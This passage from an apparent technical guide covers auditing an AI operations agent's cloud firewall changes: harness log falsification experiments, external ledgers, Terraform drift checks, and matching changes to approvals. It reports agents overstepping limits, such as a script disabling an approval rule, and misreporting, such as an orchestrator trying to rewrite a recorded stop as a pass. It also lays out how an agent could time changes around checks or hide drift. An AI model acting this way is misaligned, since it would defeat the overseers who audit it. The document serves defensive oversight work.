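Because it is an average, a fidelity score can also hide what matters most, which is how many changes Calder can fully check. If every entry lacks only its port, fidelity is 0.8 and Calder can't fully check any change. If half of the entries are complete and the other half lack two details each, fidelity is still 0.8, but Calder can fully check half of the changes.

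Coverage is harder to measure than fidelity, because the total must include actions missing from the log. Researchers running an experiment can count those actions from outside. In normal operation, Calder would need to estimate them or compare the log with a second record.

### Harnesses that write false records

Cloud logs cover requests to the cloud, but much of an agent's work involves only the harness, the model and the machine where the harness runs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who wasn't there could check a harness's record of that work.

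An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing similar, and three had only an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. A language model made these judgments and had to cite lines of code for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

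The team then made aider, a coding tool, falsify its own record in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a passage the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The team had given aider's record a hash chain, and the chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were already false when aider wrote them.

Harnesses can also lose entries without anyone interfering. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its refusal. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent. If every call counts as a relevant action, action coverage was 91%. SWE-agent had refused 35 of the missing calls, so they changed nothing, and the other two are unexplained. But a reader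 of the records would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

### How often readers noticed an alteration

To test whether careful reading could replace an independent record, Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records of coding tasks. They removed something, changed it or added something that never happened. Three language models and 20 volunteers then judged whether records had been altered, without seeing the two versions side by side.

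| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive if false records are rare. If 10 records in 1,000 were false, a reader with Gemini's rates would flag eight or nine of them, along with more than 400 honest ones. A reader with Sonnet's rates would flag about five false records and about 50 honest ones.

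The team had refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't reliably pick the altered one, so clumsier changes might be easier to notice. Professional auditors might also do better than the volunteers, who were acquaintances of the researchers.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the team asked Sonnet directly whether aider's records were faithful, it flagged as doubtful all 14 records with an invented passage, but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, compared with 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Stronger models will probably spot invented text more reliably, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

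The records still helped identify what went wrong. The three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the harness's record, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. But all three overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who uses a model to read agent logs shouldn't rely on the model's estimate of how much support for its answer comes from those other sources.

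### Checking the record against an outside ledger

A harness has to communicate with the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues recorded both in a separate ledger. A proxy logged every request from the harness and every reply from the model, and the ledger also recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed. In the strictest tests, the harness ran on an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy, and the harness's database account couldn't write entries in the outside recorder's name.

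A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, one item at a time. An item was a piece of text from the model, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. If $L$ is the set of items in the ledger and $R$ the set in the harness's record, then

$$L \setminus R \;\text{ contains omissions, and }\; R \setminus L \;\text{ contains inventions and rewritten items.}$$

A short list of exceptions covered text that a harness has good reason to write itself.

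The most convincing test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The team fixed every rule and exception before the first run, then altered copies of the resulting records. The comparison program found 64 of the 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of SWE-agent's unaltered records, but those calls were in fact missing. A program with very lenient rules could also avoid false alarms, so the team compared 199 unaltered records, including these 84, with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the program flagged all 199.

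In an earlier test on records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. With the exceptions that the team had named in advance, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a harness saves the last tool output of a run without sending it back to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy. With the final list of exceptions, the program flagged one unaltered record, but the team had written part of that list after reading these records. The later test is better evidence that false alarms are rare because the team fixed its rules in advance. When the team applied the same rules to two more harnesses, the program found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms, this time on 56 unaltered records.

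The team also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It missed the other 35, which copied genuine text from the same record, because it only checked whether the ledger contained that text. A stricter version, which generally lets each ledger entry account for one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one of the harnesses.

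### Why the ledger needs both boundaries

A harness can mislead the model as well as the auditor. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change failing software test results to passes before saving them or sending them to the model. Eleven of the 14 runs had a failing result to change. The model side of the ledger contained the false result the harness had sent, so it matched the harness's record.

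When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. The operating system recorded the real exit codes, which contradicted the false result in all 11 runs. The same check raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

Adding the model side of the ledger could even make a reader's judgment worse. The agent fixed the software fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false test results. In the other two, Sonnet correctly judged from the harness's record alone that the fault remained. With the ledger as well, it wrongly judged both times that the agent had fixed it. The ledger was an accurate copy of a false message, and Sonnet may have taken it as confirmation.

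Records from the environment side aren't enough by themselves either. If a harness deletes one of the model's messages from its record, no program fails and no exit code looks wrong. Exit codes also can't show what a test printed. The main test missed two alterations. One was to a run's final tool output, which the harness never sent to the model.

Suppose the cloud rejects a rule that Calder's agent requests, but a faulty harness reports to the model that the rule is in place. The agent reports success, and its log matches a record of everything the model received, but CloudTrail shows the rejected request. For firewall changes, the environment is Amazon's cloud rather than the agent's own machine, so CloudTrail records the outcome, as exit codes did in the experiment. A record at the model boundary would help Calder understand why the agent reported success, but CloudTrail is the record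 to compare with the approvals.

### Checking the party that keeps the ledger

If Calder ran such a ledger itself, a customer would wonder whether Calder had edited it. In the experiment, the ledger was a database table where the recording programs could add entries but not change existing ones, although the table's owner could still remove that protection.

The model provider may store its own copies of the requests it receives and the responses it returns. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 main runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. Those copies also matched, but no outside party could confirm the remaining calls. The provider also can't confirm which programs ran or which files changed on the customer's machine.

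Keeping the ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about one millisecond per call, and the stored ledger was 2.78 times the size of the harness's records, mostly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. The evidence for how well it works comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so an operations agent that runs for days might produce more exceptions and false alarms.

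An auditor can avoid relying on Calder's copy of the firewall changes by getting the entries for every region from Amazon's 90-day history before they expire. Amazon keeps no such history for file deletions and other data events, so the auditor has to rely on the trail that Calder set up.

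## Detecting infrastructure that differs from its approved description

CloudTrail lists the requests that changed Calder's firewall. Calder can also check the live firewall for drift, meaning differences from its approved description. An unexplained difference may be the first sign that the agent has found a way around the gateway.

### Three versions of one firewall

Infrastructure as code is the name for managing servers, networks and firewalls through text files and a tool such as Terraform. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, distinguish three versions of the infrastructure:

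- The declared configuration is the set of files, which state what should exist.
- The stored state is Terraform's own record of the objects it manages, with their identifiers and settings.
- The live system is what actually exists in the cloud.

The cloud offers no single description of the live system. Terraform has to request the details of each object separately, so it normally looks up only the objects already in its stored state.

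Suppose Calder keeps its permanent firewall rules in Terraform files and uses the gateway for urgent changes. When the gateway adds the contractor's rule at 14:06 on 3 March, the live firewall gains a rule that is in neither the files nor Terraform's stored state.

The command `terraform plan` can reveal the difference. According to *terraform plan command*, a page in HashiCorp's Terraform manual, the command first reads the live objects to update the stored state. It then compares the result with the files and proposes changes that would make the live system match them. Here it would propose deleting the contractor's rule. An engineer who applied that plan at 14:30, perhaps to make an unrelated change, would lock the contractor out in the middle of the repair.

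A refresh-only plan compares the live system with the stored state and proposes no changes to the cloud. It is a better check for drift than a normal plan, which also lists edits that engineers have made to the files but not yet applied. A difference in a normal plan therefore doesn't prove that anyone changed the live firewall.

### What a drift check reports and ignores

HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* is a tutorial that creates drift on purpose. Terraform first sets up a server and a firewall group, `sg_ssh`, that opens port 22. The reader then makes three changes with Amazon's command-line tool:

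1. Create a second firewall group, `sg_web`.
2. Add a rule to `sg_web` that opens port 8080 to the whole internet.
3. Attach `sg_web` to the server in place of `sg_ssh`.

A refresh-only plan then shows one changed object, the server, with one identifier removed from its list of firewall groups and another added. The plan doesn't mention port 8080 or the internet, because Terraform never managed `sg_web` or its rule. The reader has to look up the new identifier in the cloud to learn what the change did.

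The server's attachment at least gives the reader a clue. If Calder's agent instead started a new server with its own open firewall group, no managed object would change, and the plan could show nothing.

Terraform 1.12 and later can search for objects it doesn't manage, as HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* describes. But someone has to list the types of object to search for, and Terraform's plug-in for the cloud provider has to support each type. Each search returns at most 100 results by default, so if Calder had 130 firewall groups, it would have to raise the limit to see them all.

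A check can also overlook an extra rule in a firewall group that Terraform does manage. Engineers can list a group's rules inside the group's own description or describe each rule as a separate object. In *Exclusive Relationship Management Resources*, a design proposal for Terraform's AWS plug-in, jar-b (2024) explains that only the first style gives Terraform exclusive control. Terraform then plans to remove any rule missing from the description. When rules are separate objects, Terraform manages only the ones it has and leaves others alone, so if Calder used that style, a normal plan might not propose removing the contractor's rule.

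Defining rules as separate objects avoids the circular reference that arises when two groups each allow traffic from the other, which Terraform can't process. But Terraform can then no longer remove rules that someone added outside it, as a developer acknowledges in *Discussion of AWS Security Group Rules for absolute management*. The 2024 proposal was to add an object that lists every permitted rule. Pulumi's *VpcSecurityGroupRulesExclusive* (2026) documents such an object for firewall groups. It removes unlisted rules only when someone applies the configuration, so the agent could add a rule and use it before then.

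Some settings narrow the check further. According to HashiCorp's documentation, `ignore_changes` tells Terraform to disregard chosen settings when it plans updates. `-refresh=false` makes a plan ignore changes made outside Terraform, and `-target` limits a plan to selected objects and their dependencies. Anyone who can edit the Terraform files or the plan command can therefore hide drift without touching the firewall. Calder could test its check by adding a harmless extra rule to an unused firewall group and seeing whether anyone gets an alert.

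### Drift is not the same as lack of authorization

Drift describes whether the firewall matches the code. Calder's claim is about whether someone authorized each change, and the answers can differ:

| | Firewall matches the code | Firewall differs from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | An engineer approves an edit to the code, and Terraform applies it | An engineer approves an emergency rule, and the gateway adds it directly |
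| Not authorized | The agent merges an unapproved edit into the code, and Terraform applies it | The agent adds a rule with a leftover key |

A drift check can flag both cases in the right-hand column, but only the second contradicts the claim. Legitimate drift is probably common. In interviews with a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues learned that engineers bypass their infrastructure code to fix urgent faults, test performance settings and turn on extra logging to investigate problems. They often have valid reasons but forget to update the code afterwards.

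An unapproved edit to the description is more dangerous because it causes no drift. At the startup Manji studied, an agent's script briefly switched off the approval rule to merge one change. If that change had opened a port in a Terraform file, Terraform would have opened the port in the firewall, and every later drift check would have passed because the firewall matched the file.

A clean drift check therefore helps Calder only if someone approved the description. Calder should compare the firewall with a specific approved version of the code, and store the hash of that version where the agent can't change it. Calder should also confirm that Terraform applied that version.

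### From a difference to an approval

A refresh-only plan gives the old and new values of a setting, but not who changed it or when. To find out whether someone authorized the change, Calder has to follow three steps:

1. Take the identifier of the object that differs, such as the extra firewall rule.
2. Search the cloud's log for the request that created or changed that object, and note the account, time and exact details.
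3. Look for an approval that covers those details and that someone issued before the request.

The first search can start with the period between the last check that didn't show the difference and the first that did. If the earlier check couldn't have detected that kind of object, the search has to go back further.

One reported difference can trace back to several requests. HashiCorp's tutorial makes three changes, but the plan reports only one. An approval to attach `sg_web` to the server wouldn't cover the rule that opened port 8080, so Calder would need to find an approval for that request too. The log may also lack an entry for the change, for the reasons that apply to any cloud log.

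NSync, built by Yang and colleagues, automates part of this work. It is designed to update Terraform files after someone changes the cloud without using Terraform. Terraform, Amazon's web console and its command-line tool all send requests to the same cloud interfaces, so NSync starts from CloudTrail's list of those requests. This also lets it find new objects that Terraform has never managed.

NSync discards read-only requests and keeps the successful attempt when a request was repeated. A language model then labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. NSync works out which changes were still in place at the end. A language model edits the Terraform files to include them, checks whether any drift remains, and revises its edits.

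To test NSync, the team made 372 sets of changes across five Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 objects each. The average number of logged requests per test ranged from 183 to 3,736 across the projects, but only about 8 to 10 of those requests changed anything. NSync produced a correct update in at least one of three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent using the same model.

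On a single attempt, NSync was right 80% of the time and the other agent 49%. The single-attempt figures are closer to what engineers would see, because they wouldn't have the researchers' answer key to pick out the correct attempt. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

An auditor would need some of the data that NSync discards. NSync removes request times and treats account details as noise, but Calder needs both to find an approval. NSync also drops pairs of changes that cancel each other out. If the agent attached a disk of customer records to another server, copied the records and detached the disk, the final list would omit the attachment. Calder could use NSync's method to group related requests, but it should match approvals against the original log.

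### Changes that come and go between checks

A drift check is a snapshot, so it can miss a change that someone has already undone. Suppose checks run at regular intervals of length $T$, and a change lasts for a time $L$. If the change starts at a random moment, the wait $W$ until the next check is equally likely to be any length from 0 to $T$. The check catches the change if $W \le L$, so

$$P(\text{seen}) = \begin{cases} L/T & \text{if } L < T \\ 1 & \text{if } L \ge T \end{cases}$$

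If the agent opens a port for ten minutes and Calder checks every hour, the probability that a check happens while the port is open is 10/60, or one in six. With daily checks, it falls to one in 144.

Repeated changes are easier to catch. If the agent opens the port $n$ times at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one check finds it open is

$$1 - (1 - L/T)^n$$

If there are ten openings of ten minutes each and Calder checks hourly, it has an 84% chance of seeing at least one, which would be enough to refute its claim. On average, though, it would see fewer than two of the ten.

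The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't time its changes around the checks. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can check for drift automatically, and its Drift page shows when the next check is due, according to HashiCorp's *Health*. An agent that can read that page could open a port just after one check and close it before the next. Calder could instead run checks at random times. If the average gap between them is $T$, the probability of detection becomes $1 - e^{-L/T}$. For ten minutes and an average gap of an hour, this is 15.4%, slightly less than one in six, but the agent can't reduce it by timing its changes.

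Checks may also run less often than Calder expects. HCP Terraform cancels a drift check if someone starts a new Terraform run. If a run fails, even a preview, it pauses all checks until another run succeeds. If Calder's agent can start runs, it could accidentally stop the checks by submitting a faulty file. Calder should therefore record when each check finishes and use the actual gaps between checks for $T$.

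CloudTrail can show a port opening and closing however briefly it stayed open, so it is better than snapshots for detecting short-lived changes. Drift checks are still worth running because they don't depend on CloudTrail's log. If the log lost the entry for a new firewall rule, a drift check that covers the rule could still find the rule in the live firewall.

### When the check returns a wrong answer

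A check may report no problems because the check itself failed. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) addresses tools that appear to work but return false or empty answers. In one example, a tool uses a stored list of addresses to test whether a server responds. If someone has since reassigned an address, the tool may contact another machine and report that the original server is healthy.

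RIVA uses two language-model agents. One goes through the infrastructure's specification and decides what to verify. The other devises a check, runs it and records the result. The first agent can reach a conclusion only after the second has checked the same property with two different tools. If one tool returns a false result, the other tool's result may contradict it.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of exercises in which agents diagnose faults in cloud systems. They simulated a broken tool by making either the log reader or the performance measurement reader return nothing. They compared RIVA with a single agent that could draw its conclusion from one tool.

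| Average tasks solved | Single agent | RIVA |
|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 28.0% | 43.8% |
| One tool returning nothing | 27.3% | 50.0% |

RIVA solved more tasks in both conditions, but its higher score with a broken tool is odd. This may be chance, since the team ran each task only five times. Abuzakuk and colleagues also noticed that empty logs sometimes helped the single agent, because it then concentrated on the shorter performance data. Both systems used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, and stronger models would probably score higher. The tasks involved diagnosing incidents rather than comparing Terraform files with a live cloud, so the results are only indirect evidence about drift checks.

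When the team required three different tools instead of two, RIVA solved nothing. AIOpsLab didn't offer enough ways to check the same thing, so RIVA kept looking for a third until it ran out of steps. Calder should choose its second method in advance. It could read the firewall's rules from the cloud, then try to connect to the port from an outside machine. If the rules show the port closed but the connection succeeds, Calder should investigate. Two tools that send the same request to the cloud would be a weaker pair, because one fault could make both wrong.

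Even simple automation can mistake a failed check for one that found no changes. With the option `-detailed-exitcode`, `terraform plan` exits with 0 if it finds no changes, 1 if it fails and 2 if it finds changes. A script that raises an alert only for 2 will raise none when the check fails.

### Filtering the alerts

An organization that checks everything will find many harmless differences, and its engineers may stop reading the alerts. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a program that sorts Terraform drift into four levels of severity:

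- Critical covers firewall rules, permissions and encryption-key policies.
- High covers such things as server size, database versions and storage encryption.
- Medium is the default for settings that no rule covers.
- Low covers labels and descriptions.

Bhagvanthakur tested tfdrift on more than 150 Terraform workspaces, each a separately managed part of a test environment. Of the 62 deliberate changes in the test, 34 came from autoscaling, the routine adding and removing of servers as demand changes. Showing only High and Critical alerts cut the number of alerts from 62 to 17.

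Bhagvanthakur reports that these alerts kept 94% of the security-relevant changes, but the underlying count is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. The alerts left out a change to a Lambda function's runtime, which is the software that runs a small program stored in Amazon's cloud. No rule covered this change, so tfdrift rated it Medium. Bhagvanthakur cautions that eight changes are too few for a reliable estimate.

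Either percentage is a problem for a claim about every change. If nobody had authorized the runtime change, the claim would be false, and an engineer who read only the filtered alerts wouldn't find out. The filter also applies the same rules every time, so if the agent made 100 such runtime changes, the filter would hide all 100 rather than six or twelve.

The filtered alerts could refute the claim but not support it, because the other 45 changes might include an unapproved one. Calder could use severity to decide which differences to investigate first, then compare all of them with its approvals. Calder's policy, not tfdrift's ratings, must also determine which changes need approval. Even a label change may need it, because some cloud permissions depend on labels.

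A larger gap appeared before the filtering began, when 80% of the workspaces initially failed to scan, mostly because the command omitted their settings files. After Bhagvanthakur made tfdrift find those files automatically, 85% scanned successfully. A company with the same success rate would have no drift results for about one workspace in seven and should count those as unchecked.

### How a new baseline can hide a change

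Once Calder finds an extra firewall rule, it can remove the rule or accept it. Either choice can make later checks come back clean. Suppose the rule belongs to a group over which Terraform has exclusive control:

| What Calder does | Next refresh-only plan | Next normal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Records the rule in the stored state | Reports nothing | Proposes removing the rule |
| Adds the rule to the code and the stored state | Reports nothing | Reports nothing |
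| Removes the rule from the firewall | Reports nothing | Reports nothing |

HashiCorp's tutorial shows the first response. After a warning that "There is no undo," the command `terraform apply -refresh-only` copies the live settings into the stored state, which is the record Terraform compares the firewall with. The firewall itself stays the same. A company that runs only refresh-only plans would then no longer see the drift.

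Adding an unauthorized firewall rule to the code hides it more thoroughly. NSync currently treats every change it finds as one that belongs in the code, and Yang and colleagues leave deciding which changes to reject to future work. If the agent opened a port without permission, NSync could write that rule into Calder's Terraform files. An engineer might approve the edit because it accurately describes the firewall. An auditor would later find the same rule in the live system and the code, along with an approval for the edit dated after the port opened.

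To catch this, Calder would have to compare the time of the approval with the time of the original request in the cloud's log. Terraform's `import` blocks can make this easier. Engineers can write one in the code when they bring an existing object under Terraform's management, and HashiCorp suggests keeping these blocks as a record of where objects came from. An auditor could use them to find objects that existed before their descriptions did.

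Resetting a baseline doesn't require bad intentions. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine of their own projects, including software and books, done with the coding agent Claude Code. In their workflow, an orchestrating agent gives each task to another agent, along with a list of files that agent may change. Before each round of work, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder. After each block of tasks, it compares the folder with this baseline and is supposed to stop if it finds a change to any file the tasks didn't list.

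The orchestrator reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped because of them in four. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronized the folder with cloud storage. On at least three other occasions, the orchestrator took a new baseline that included changes made outside the tasks. It once created a file at the authors' request and added it to the baseline. Another time, it moved files on their instructions and then took a new inventory. In a third case, the synchronization program moved a whole folder to the trash, and the orchestrator restored the files before starting a new baseline.

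Each of these resets had an understandable reason, and in two cases Abdo and Brom had asked for the change. But later checks would treat the result as normal, because the new baseline didn't distinguish changes made by approved tasks from other changes. The orchestrator also tried to rewrite one recorded stop as a pass, and failed only because its script edited the wrong row. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code helped analyze its own logs, so the study can't show how often this happens elsewhere. It does show the danger of letting the same agent run the check, judge the result and replace the baseline.

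Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the checks, compare hashes of the files' contents and save an inventory after every block, but they haven't tested this. The orchestrator had saved only 38 inventories, so nobody could repeat its 247 comparisons.

Calder could apply the same idea to its firewall by treating each baseline like an opening balance in a set of accounts. If $B_n$ is the old set of rules and $B_{n+1}$ the new one, every rule in

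$$(B_{n+1} \setminus B_n) \;\cup\; (B_n \setminus B_{n+1})$$

is one that somebody added or removed between the two baselines. Before accepting the new baseline, Calder would find the request and the approval behind each of those rules, and save both baselines where the agent can't edit them. A rule that the agent added and removed between the two baselines would appear in neither, so Calder would still have to look for it in CloudTrail.

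## Matching changes to approvals in both directions

Calder gets a list of firewall changes from CloudTrail and a list of approvals from the approval service. It has to pair the entries one by one, then explain every entry left over on either list. Equal totals would prove very little, because a month with 200 of each could contain ten changes that nobody approved and ten approvals that the agent never used.

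### The matching steps

1. Write down the period, the policy version, the kinds of change the claim covers and what counts as one change. Calder counts each firewall rule that someone adds, edits or removes.
2. Export both lists. Include changes from every account, because the agent may have used an account other than its own. Include earlier approvals that were still valid when the period began.
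3. Copy both lists into one format, with the same time zone, address notation and permanent identifiers. Keep the originals.
4. Set aside requests that failed. Combine log entries that describe one change, and split entries that describe several.
5. Take the changes in order of time. For each one, find the approval with the same correlation identifier. At Calder the link runs through the gateway's log, which stores that identifier beside the cloud's identifier for the rule.
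6. Compare the agent, operation, target and arguments in the approval with those in the change.
7. Check that someone issued the approval before the change, and that it hadn't expired or been withdrawn.
8. Check that no earlier change has used up the approval. If every check passes, record the pair.
9. List each change and approval without a partner, and note which check failed.
10. Look for evidence that explains each leftover entry, and give it a verdict.

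A mistake in step 3 can hide a violation. If the conversion shortened 203.0.113.0/24 to 203.0.113.0, a rule for 256 addresses would match an approval for one. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the manual US government auditors use to test computer controls, has auditors check that an organization converts its logs to a single format without altering the original records.

Without a shared identifier in step 5, Calder would have to pair entries by time and content, and it could pair the wrong ones. Manji matched agents' commands to GitHub's records by time, then checked 30 of the matches by hand. One match was wrong because it credited a merge to a command that stopped before finishing, when a later command had performed the merge.

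### Retries, batches, clocks and late entries

Suppose the gateway sends a command, loses its connection before the reply arrives, and sends the command again. CloudTrail then records two requests. If the command adds a firewall rule, Amazon rejects the second request because the rule already exists, and step 4 removes that request. Other commands can succeed twice. For example, repeating a command to start a server might start two servers, making two changes under one approval.

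The matching program therefore needs the result of each attempt. GitHub returns only the latest run of a test by default, so Manji's program requests every run, in case a rerun hides an earlier failure. A script at Manji's firm had already made a similar mistake. After a rerun, it read a summary of the tests instead of the result of the required one, and recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth merged before that test had started.

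One log entry can also contain several changes. A single AWS command can add five firewall rules, and CloudTrail records the command as one request. If Calder counted requests instead of rules, an agent with approval for one rule could add four more in the same command and the totals would still agree. Batch approvals also need one line for each rule. If an approval allows five uses, the program counts them chronologically and leaves the sixth change unmatched.

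Clocks cause trouble when an approval and a change are seconds apart. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible difference between the approval service's clock and Amazon's. With $t_a$ as the recorded time of the approval and $t_c$ as that of the change,

$$t_c - t_a > \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the approval came first}, \qquad t_a - t_c > \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the change came first.}$$

When the gap is $\delta$ or less, the times don't show whether the approval or the change came first. Calder can avoid this problem by having the approval service create a random number when the engineer approves. The gateway writes that number into the new rule's description, which CloudTrail records with the request. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the approval must have come before the request, regardless of the recorded times.

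When Calder repeats the comparison to pick up late log entries, it should keep the lists of unmatched items from both runs, so that nobody can remove an item between runs unnoticed.

Records of approvals can also disappear. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* (Sathyanarayanan, 2023) describes teams that approve changes in chat messages, which some companies delete after 60 to 90 days. An auditor who arrives in July might find no record of an approval from March.

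Cancelled approvals cause the opposite error if they stay in the records. In the last weeks of Manji's study, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because the code had changed after the review. Those approvals are still visible in the history, so a program that counted them would match some changes to approvals of an older version.

### One month, worked through

Suppose that in March Calder exports 200 firewall changes from CloudTrail and 190 approvals, each good for one use. The claim is that every firewall change the agent caused had its own approval, issued beforehand and still valid. The program pairs 184 changes with 184 approvals, which leaves 16 changes and 6 approvals:

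| Group | Number | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched changes | 184 | Every check passed | Complied |
| Emergency changes by staff | 6 | Engineers made them from accounts the agent can't use | Outside the claim |
| Automatic changes by Amazon | 5 | A service that an engineer set up in January adjusted its own rules | Outside the claim |
| Repeats of single-use approvals | 3 | The gateway sent a second command under an approval that the agent had already used | CONTRADICTED |
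| Unexplained changes | 2 | They came from a deployment pipeline that both the agent and the engineers can start | UNDECIDABLE |
| Approvals refused or failed at execution | 4 | The gateway refused two commands and Amazon rejected two | No change, so no violation |
| Expired approval | 1 | The agent never used it | No change, so no violation |
| Approval with no recorded effect | 1 | The gateway's log shows that the change succeeded, but CloudTrail has no entry | No violation found, but the list of changes is incomplete |

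The totals differ by ten, the difference between 16 and 6. Anyone who compared only the totals would have looked for ten exceptions instead of 22.

Any one of the three repeats would be enough to contradict the whole claim. In each case, the agent opened a port, closed it, and opened it again that afternoon under the same approval. The gateway should have refused the second opening, but it had lost its list of used approval numbers in a restart. The port had been closed in between, so the second command made a real change and wasn't a retry. This conclusion assumes that the approval service's log is complete.

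If the policy had allowed the agent to reuse an approval until it expired, the repeats would have complied. The claim would then be UNDECIDABLE because of the two changes from the pipeline. The pipeline's log might show that an engineer started it both times, which would put those changes outside the claim too. The claim still wouldn't be SUPPORTED, because the approval with no recorded effect shows that CloudTrail's list lacks at least one change. Calder would have to find out why. Calder might have searched the wrong region or exported the list before the entry arrived.

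A summary that "92% of changes had a matching approval" would be accurate but misleading, because it includes 11 changes that the claim doesn't cover. Of the other 189, 184 (97.4%) complied. A reader couldn't tell from either percentage that three changes broke the policy.

The five automatic changes are outside the claim only if the agent didn't cause them. If the agent had switched on the Amazon service in March, the service's later changes to the firewall would be effects of that action and would need approval. Calder therefore has to check who set up the service as well as which account made the changes.

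Calder needs evidence that people made the six emergency changes, since an agent can act through a person's account, as the agents at Manji's firm did. A sign-in with a physical security key would be good evidence. If the claim covered every firewall change by anyone, the time of approval would also matter. According to GAO, organizations usually put an emergency change through the normal review, testing and approval soon afterwards. Administrators then check the log of emergency changes for any that never got final approval.

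Late approval still doesn't satisfy a claim that approval came first. At Manji's firm, 17 merges into protected versions of the code broke the approval rule between 28 September and 2 October, nearly all during a recorded emergency. Someone approved 13 of them afterwards and nobody ever approved the other four, so all 17 would contradict such a claim. Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under an emergency procedure differently from no approval, which is reasonable when judging how well a company manages changes.

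### What exemptions and missing entries can hide

Calder will probably see emergency and automatic changes every month, and its engineers may want the program to skip them. If $U$ is the set of leftover changes and $E$ the set of exempt ones, the engineers would then see only

$$U \setminus E$$

The report omits any violation in $E$. An exemption for "automated accounts" would remove Amazon's five changes, but also the pipeline's two unexplained ones. An exemption for changes labeled "emergency" would be worse if the agent can write the label.

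Each exemption should therefore be narrow. Calder could exempt one named Amazon service making one kind of change to one firewall group, and identify those changes only by details the agent can't edit. Someone should own the exemption and renew it by a set date. The program should apply it after the matching, so the exempt changes still appear in the report with a count. A jump from five automatic changes to fifty would be easy to notice.

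Skipping a category of changes can hide failures. The main results of Manji's study leave out 63 merges by a bot that updates outside software packages, but Manji ran the same check on them and reported the result. Before the firm began working under its approval rule, only 24 of the bot's 51 merges had both an approval and a passing test, so a program that ignored the bot would have missed 27 failures. All 12 later merges had both.

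Matching can miss a change that CloudTrail didn't record, even if the change isn't exempt. The matching starts from the 200 changes in CloudTrail, so an unrecorded 201st wouldn't affect any verdict. Calder found the one missing change in March because it had an approval. If the agent makes a change without approval and CloudTrail doesn't record it, there is no unmatched change or approval to reveal it.

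### How auditors test a list of changes

Auditors call the list of items they test the population, and they must check the list itself before testing the items on it. Moschella, in *SOC 2 Challenges*, warns against taking the list from the system where the control begins. In Moschella's example, a company must promptly close the accounts of employees who leave. The IT team learns of departures from support tickets, so a list made from tickets omits anyone who left without a ticket being filed. The payroll system is a better source. For firewall changes, Moschella recommends a list from the firewall itself, which usually requires the company to turn on optional logging. If Calder had used its approval service as the list of changes, every change would have appeared to be approved.

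Tracing changes in the system back to their approvals finds changes that nobody approved. Manji did this by comparing the full history of the main version of the code with the list of merged pull requests, and found seven edits made without a pull request while the team was setting up the repository in July. A review of the pull requests alone could not have found them.

Tracing approvals to the system tests whether changes took effect as approved. It can also expose gaps in the list of changes, as it did for Calder in March. But it can't find a change that bypassed approval, because there is no approval to start from. Sathyanarayanan similarly notes that many tickets never lead to a change in the live system. An auditor who tests only tickets may therefore spend time on changes that didn't happen and miss some that did.

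Auditors also have to know how the company produced the list. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors of public companies in the US, has an evidence standard, *AS 1105*, that requires them to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or the company's controls over it. The standard also treats evidence that auditors obtain themselves as generally more reliable. An auditor at Calder could run the CloudTrail query themselves, or at least watch someone run it.

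Moschella advises keeping a copy of the query or a screenshot of its settings, because a report for the calendar year may look complete even if it stops on 31 October. With CloudTrail, an auditor would check the regions, accounts and event types as well as the dates. Moschella adds that people who can deploy changes shouldn't be able to alter the logs of those changes. At Calder, this applies to the agent too.

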